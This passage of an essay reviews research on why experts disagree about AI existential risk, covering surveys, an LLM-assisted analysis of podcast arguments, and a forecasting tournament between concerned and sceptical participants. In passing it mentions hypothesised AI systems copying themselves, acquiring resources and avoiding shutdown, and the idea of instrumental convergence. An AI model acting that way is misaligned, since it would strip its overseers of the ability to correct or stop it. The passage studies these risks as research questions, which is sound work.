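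Many AI researchers seem to share these priorities. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them what worries them most about AI. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of the 3,718 responses mentioned existential risk, while 11% mentioned malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% lost jobs. Karanam presents this as a correction to the headlines about extinction, but it doesn't show that researchers consider the risk negligible. The median researcher in Katja Grace's 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and a person with that estimate could easily worry more about misinformation.

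### Objections with more than one part

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* complains that it is often unclear whether philosophers who dismiss the risk are confident that there is no real danger or think people should ignore a real one. It rejects both positions as unreasonable. It argues that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, so the danger needs urgent research and precautions.

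One commenter rejected both the probability and the conclusion. They put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade at far below 1%, arguing that language models can't recognize which skills they lack and efficiently learn them. Even at 1%, the commenter would not fund safety research, because they believed that AI companies and governments already take the risk seriously and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist yet. They also opposed a ban on AI research, partly because they thought safety researchers could never learn enough to end the ban.

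The commenter's objection would still apply if the claims about risk were right, but it gives no reason to oppose safety research that clearly worked and lacked money. So a critic who says "even if you're right about the risk" can still be making an empirical objection. Even an objection to longtermism can be empirical. Thorstad, for example, accepts the longtermists' values but disputes how long humanity is likely to survive.

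The test doesn't work well for critics who deny that anyone can know the probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Another commenter argued that a forecast of 2% for the next decade is unfalsifiable, because if nothing happens, someone who said 2% and someone who said 1 in 50,000 can both claim they were right. Asking these critics to accept a figure of 10% means asking them to drop their objection. The underlying disagreement is about how good the evidence has to be before a state may act, which is partly a moral question.

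| Critic | If the critic accepted the probability and date | If the policy also worked as promised | Type of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | His main reasons would fail | Little would remain | Mainly empirical |
| Torres | The objection to replacing our species would remain | It would still remain | Moral, but not an objection to a ban |
| Lazar and colleagues | The objection about urgency would fail | Concerns about power and consent could remain | Mixed |
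| The commenter on safety research | The objection would remain at a 1% risk | It would fail | Empirical |

### What podcast guests disagree about

A few well-known critics can't show which kind of disagreement is most common. Koçak and colleagues tried to measure this with the Lex Fridman podcast, whose long interviews often feature AI researchers and executives. They analyzed almost all of the 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models did most of the work:

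1. They summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. They listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgment or a definition.
3. They added premises that the guest hadn't stated but needed for the argument to make sense.
4. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and asked whether one person could consistently hold both.
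5. When the answer was no, they looked for the premises that clashed. They counted a clash as a root disagreement if settling the others would not make it disappear.

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision.

The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs, and the models classified 7,526 of these (82%) as contradictions. The table compares the root disagreements with those in the podcast's debates about jobs and about AI companions. The last column shows the remainder after the other three.

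| Debate | Contradictory pairs | Causes | Forecasts | Current facts | Values and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 7,526 | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 15% |
| Jobs | 869 | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 7% |
| AI companions | 265 | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 40% |

On existential risk, value judgments alone accounted for 11.1% of root disagreements but were 16.6% of the premises. Current facts were 38.6% of the premises but accounted for 19.0% of the disagreements. Forecasts were 10.7% of the premises but accounted for about a quarter of the disagreements. The guests mostly agree about what AI can do today and disagree about what it will do next and whether people will be able to control it.

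The debate about AI companions has an unusually high share of disagreements about values. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that conversational AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he thinks contact with real people is better in itself, so more data on loneliness wouldn't settle their disagreement. Only about a quarter of the opposing pairs in this debate contradicted each other. In the rest, the two sides were often making claims about different things. The sample is small, with 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the high share of value disagreements could be due to chance.

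The sample for existential risk is also smaller than it looks. The 7,526 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so a single argument can appear in about a hundred pairs. Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error, and the main pattern still holds. But one host chose the guests, and most of them work in technology or science. Interviews with more religious leaders, trade unionists or civil liberties lawyers might have shown more disagreement about values.

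The models' work seems fairly reliable where people checked it. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 arguments the models had extracted and accepted 196 of them without reservation. They didn't check the later step, in which the models decided what each disagreement was about.

### The values that guests left out

Speakers often don't state their values because they consider them obvious. In the podcast study, the models had to supply 42.5% of the value judgments themselves. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method therefore includes unstated values, and that a separate project, in which opposing forecasters talked for weeks, also found little moral conflict.

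This doesn't fully answer the objection. Most people think extinction is terrible, so they can argue about whether AI is likely to cause it without arguing about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. They might disagree greatly about whether a state may imprison researchers or delay medicines to prevent it, but neither has to address this to argue about whether people can control superintelligence.

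One comparison in the study suggests that values matter more when the subject is policy. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but Dalio thinks governments should treat this as an emergency and Altman doesn't. Two of their four root disagreements are about causes, such as whether the gains will go mainly to a few people. The other two are about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action when it harms some of them. This is only one pair, but in the debate on existential risk, only about a tenth of the root disagreements are about values.

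### Eight weeks of argument

In the project that Koçak and colleagues cite, which ran in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts whom the project found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a version of which appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

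The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other. They tried to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes a prosperous world in which people have permanently lost control to AI.

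| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

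The discussions explain little of even the small change in the first two rows. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of agreement.

The most useful question Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

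Other questions could change one person's view without bringing the two sides together. To show how informative the best questions were for many participants, Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a sceptic who would move from 1% to about 3.4% after a bad sign and to 0.4% without one. A concerned participant who starts at 25% would move to 6.2% after a good sign and to 29.7% without one. If a policy breaks even at a risk of 5%, neither would change their verdict on it either way. A government that waits for evidence to produce agreement could therefore wait well beyond 2030.

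The largest disagreements were about longer-term questions. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most cognitive work this century, but disagreed about when it would be far ahead in every field. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. These are all empirical questions, and most concern causes or forecasts, as in the podcast study.

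Different habits of reasoning lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. The two groups disagreed about what counts as good evidence, which is not clearly a question of either facts or values.

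### When the forecasts matter less than the values

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years are much closer, but the question was much broader. It included a halving of the population and a large fall in well-being, so the groups may still disagree about extinction. The sceptics also expected the danger to be spread over the whole thousand years, while the concerned participants expected most of it before 2100.

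How much this difference matters depends on whose lives count. For someone who cares only about people alive today, it matters enormously whether a catastrophe comes in 2060 or 2700. A longtermist may be nearly as troubled by the later date, though it would give researchers more time to make AI safe. How bitterly people dispute the two forecasts can therefore depend on the values they share.

Some sceptics also wanted more action than their forecasts might suggest. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, because both were far too high. With eight billion people alive, those chances amount to 48 million and 1.2 billion expected deaths. A policy that removed a tenth of the risk but caused 20 million deaths would do net harm at 1%, where it would save an expected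 4.8 million lives, but net good at 25%, where it would save 120 million. So the second sceptic must either have had much less harmful policies in mind or believe that governments should do whatever it takes once a risk passes some threshold. The second belief is a moral view about risk, which comparing forecasts alone would not reveal.

Only 22 people took part in the project, and the organizers chose them because they disagreed. The project is good evidence that thoughtful people can argue about the facts for weeks without agreeing. It can't show how common each view is among experts, and it didn't test whether the two groups would support different policies.

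### Tool or agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a broader group of 111 people with experience in machine learning. Two-thirds were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or AI safety. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, think warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and believe that people can always turn off a badly behaved system. People in the other expect advanced AI to act as an agent with its own drive to survive, and worry that nobody will be able to control it.

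The disagreement is mostly empirical, but it divides the experts less sharply than public arguments suggest. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, so many evidently held both views.

Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the safety literature. Only 21% of the respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down. People who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Worry may also lead people to read more about safety. When Field gave the respondents short texts about AI risk, their views barely changed.

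Field's survey comes closer to policy than the other two studies because respondents said when people should build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ranged from "never" to as fast as possible, and the answers correlated strongly with beliefs about risk. Respondents who wanted such systems built soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who wanted them never built averaged 1.8.

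This suggests that experts' beliefs about facts have a large influence on what they want, but what they want could also influence their beliefs. A person who is excited about AI, or whose career depends on it, has a motive to believe it is safe. The question also didn't mention coercion, and someone could want nobody to build such a system but still oppose a law against it. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed responded, so those with strong opinions about safety may be overrepresented.

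### How to ask critics directly

A survey could put the sorting test to critics of a ban by randomly assigning each of them a risk, date and policy to assume, then asking whether they would support the policy. Suppose that 10% would support a ban if they assumed a 1% risk of extinction within ten years, and 60% if they assumed a 30% risk. For about half of the critics, support would then depend on where the risk lies between those figures. Suppose also that support in the 30% group rose to 85% when they also assumed that inspectors would catch every violation. Another quarter of the critics would then be objecting mainly because they doubt that a ban would work. The remaining 15% would be the most likely to have a moral objection, though some might just think that the ban would cost too much.

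The survey should ask supporters of a ban the same questions. Someone who would still want a ban if the risk were one in a million probably has another reason, such as a dislike of AI companies or a moral objection to creating posthumans. The answers would be imperfect, because people who find a 30% risk absurd may not be able to reason as if it were true.

It would be best to ask soon whether critics object to the facts or to the values. Koçak and colleagues warn that a debate now mainly about forecasts and causes could become a conflict over identity and values, which evidence is much less likely to resolve. LeCun already calls effective altruism "super toxic" and Amodei "deluded". People who see the other side that way may feel that changing their minds about a forecast means joining the enemy.
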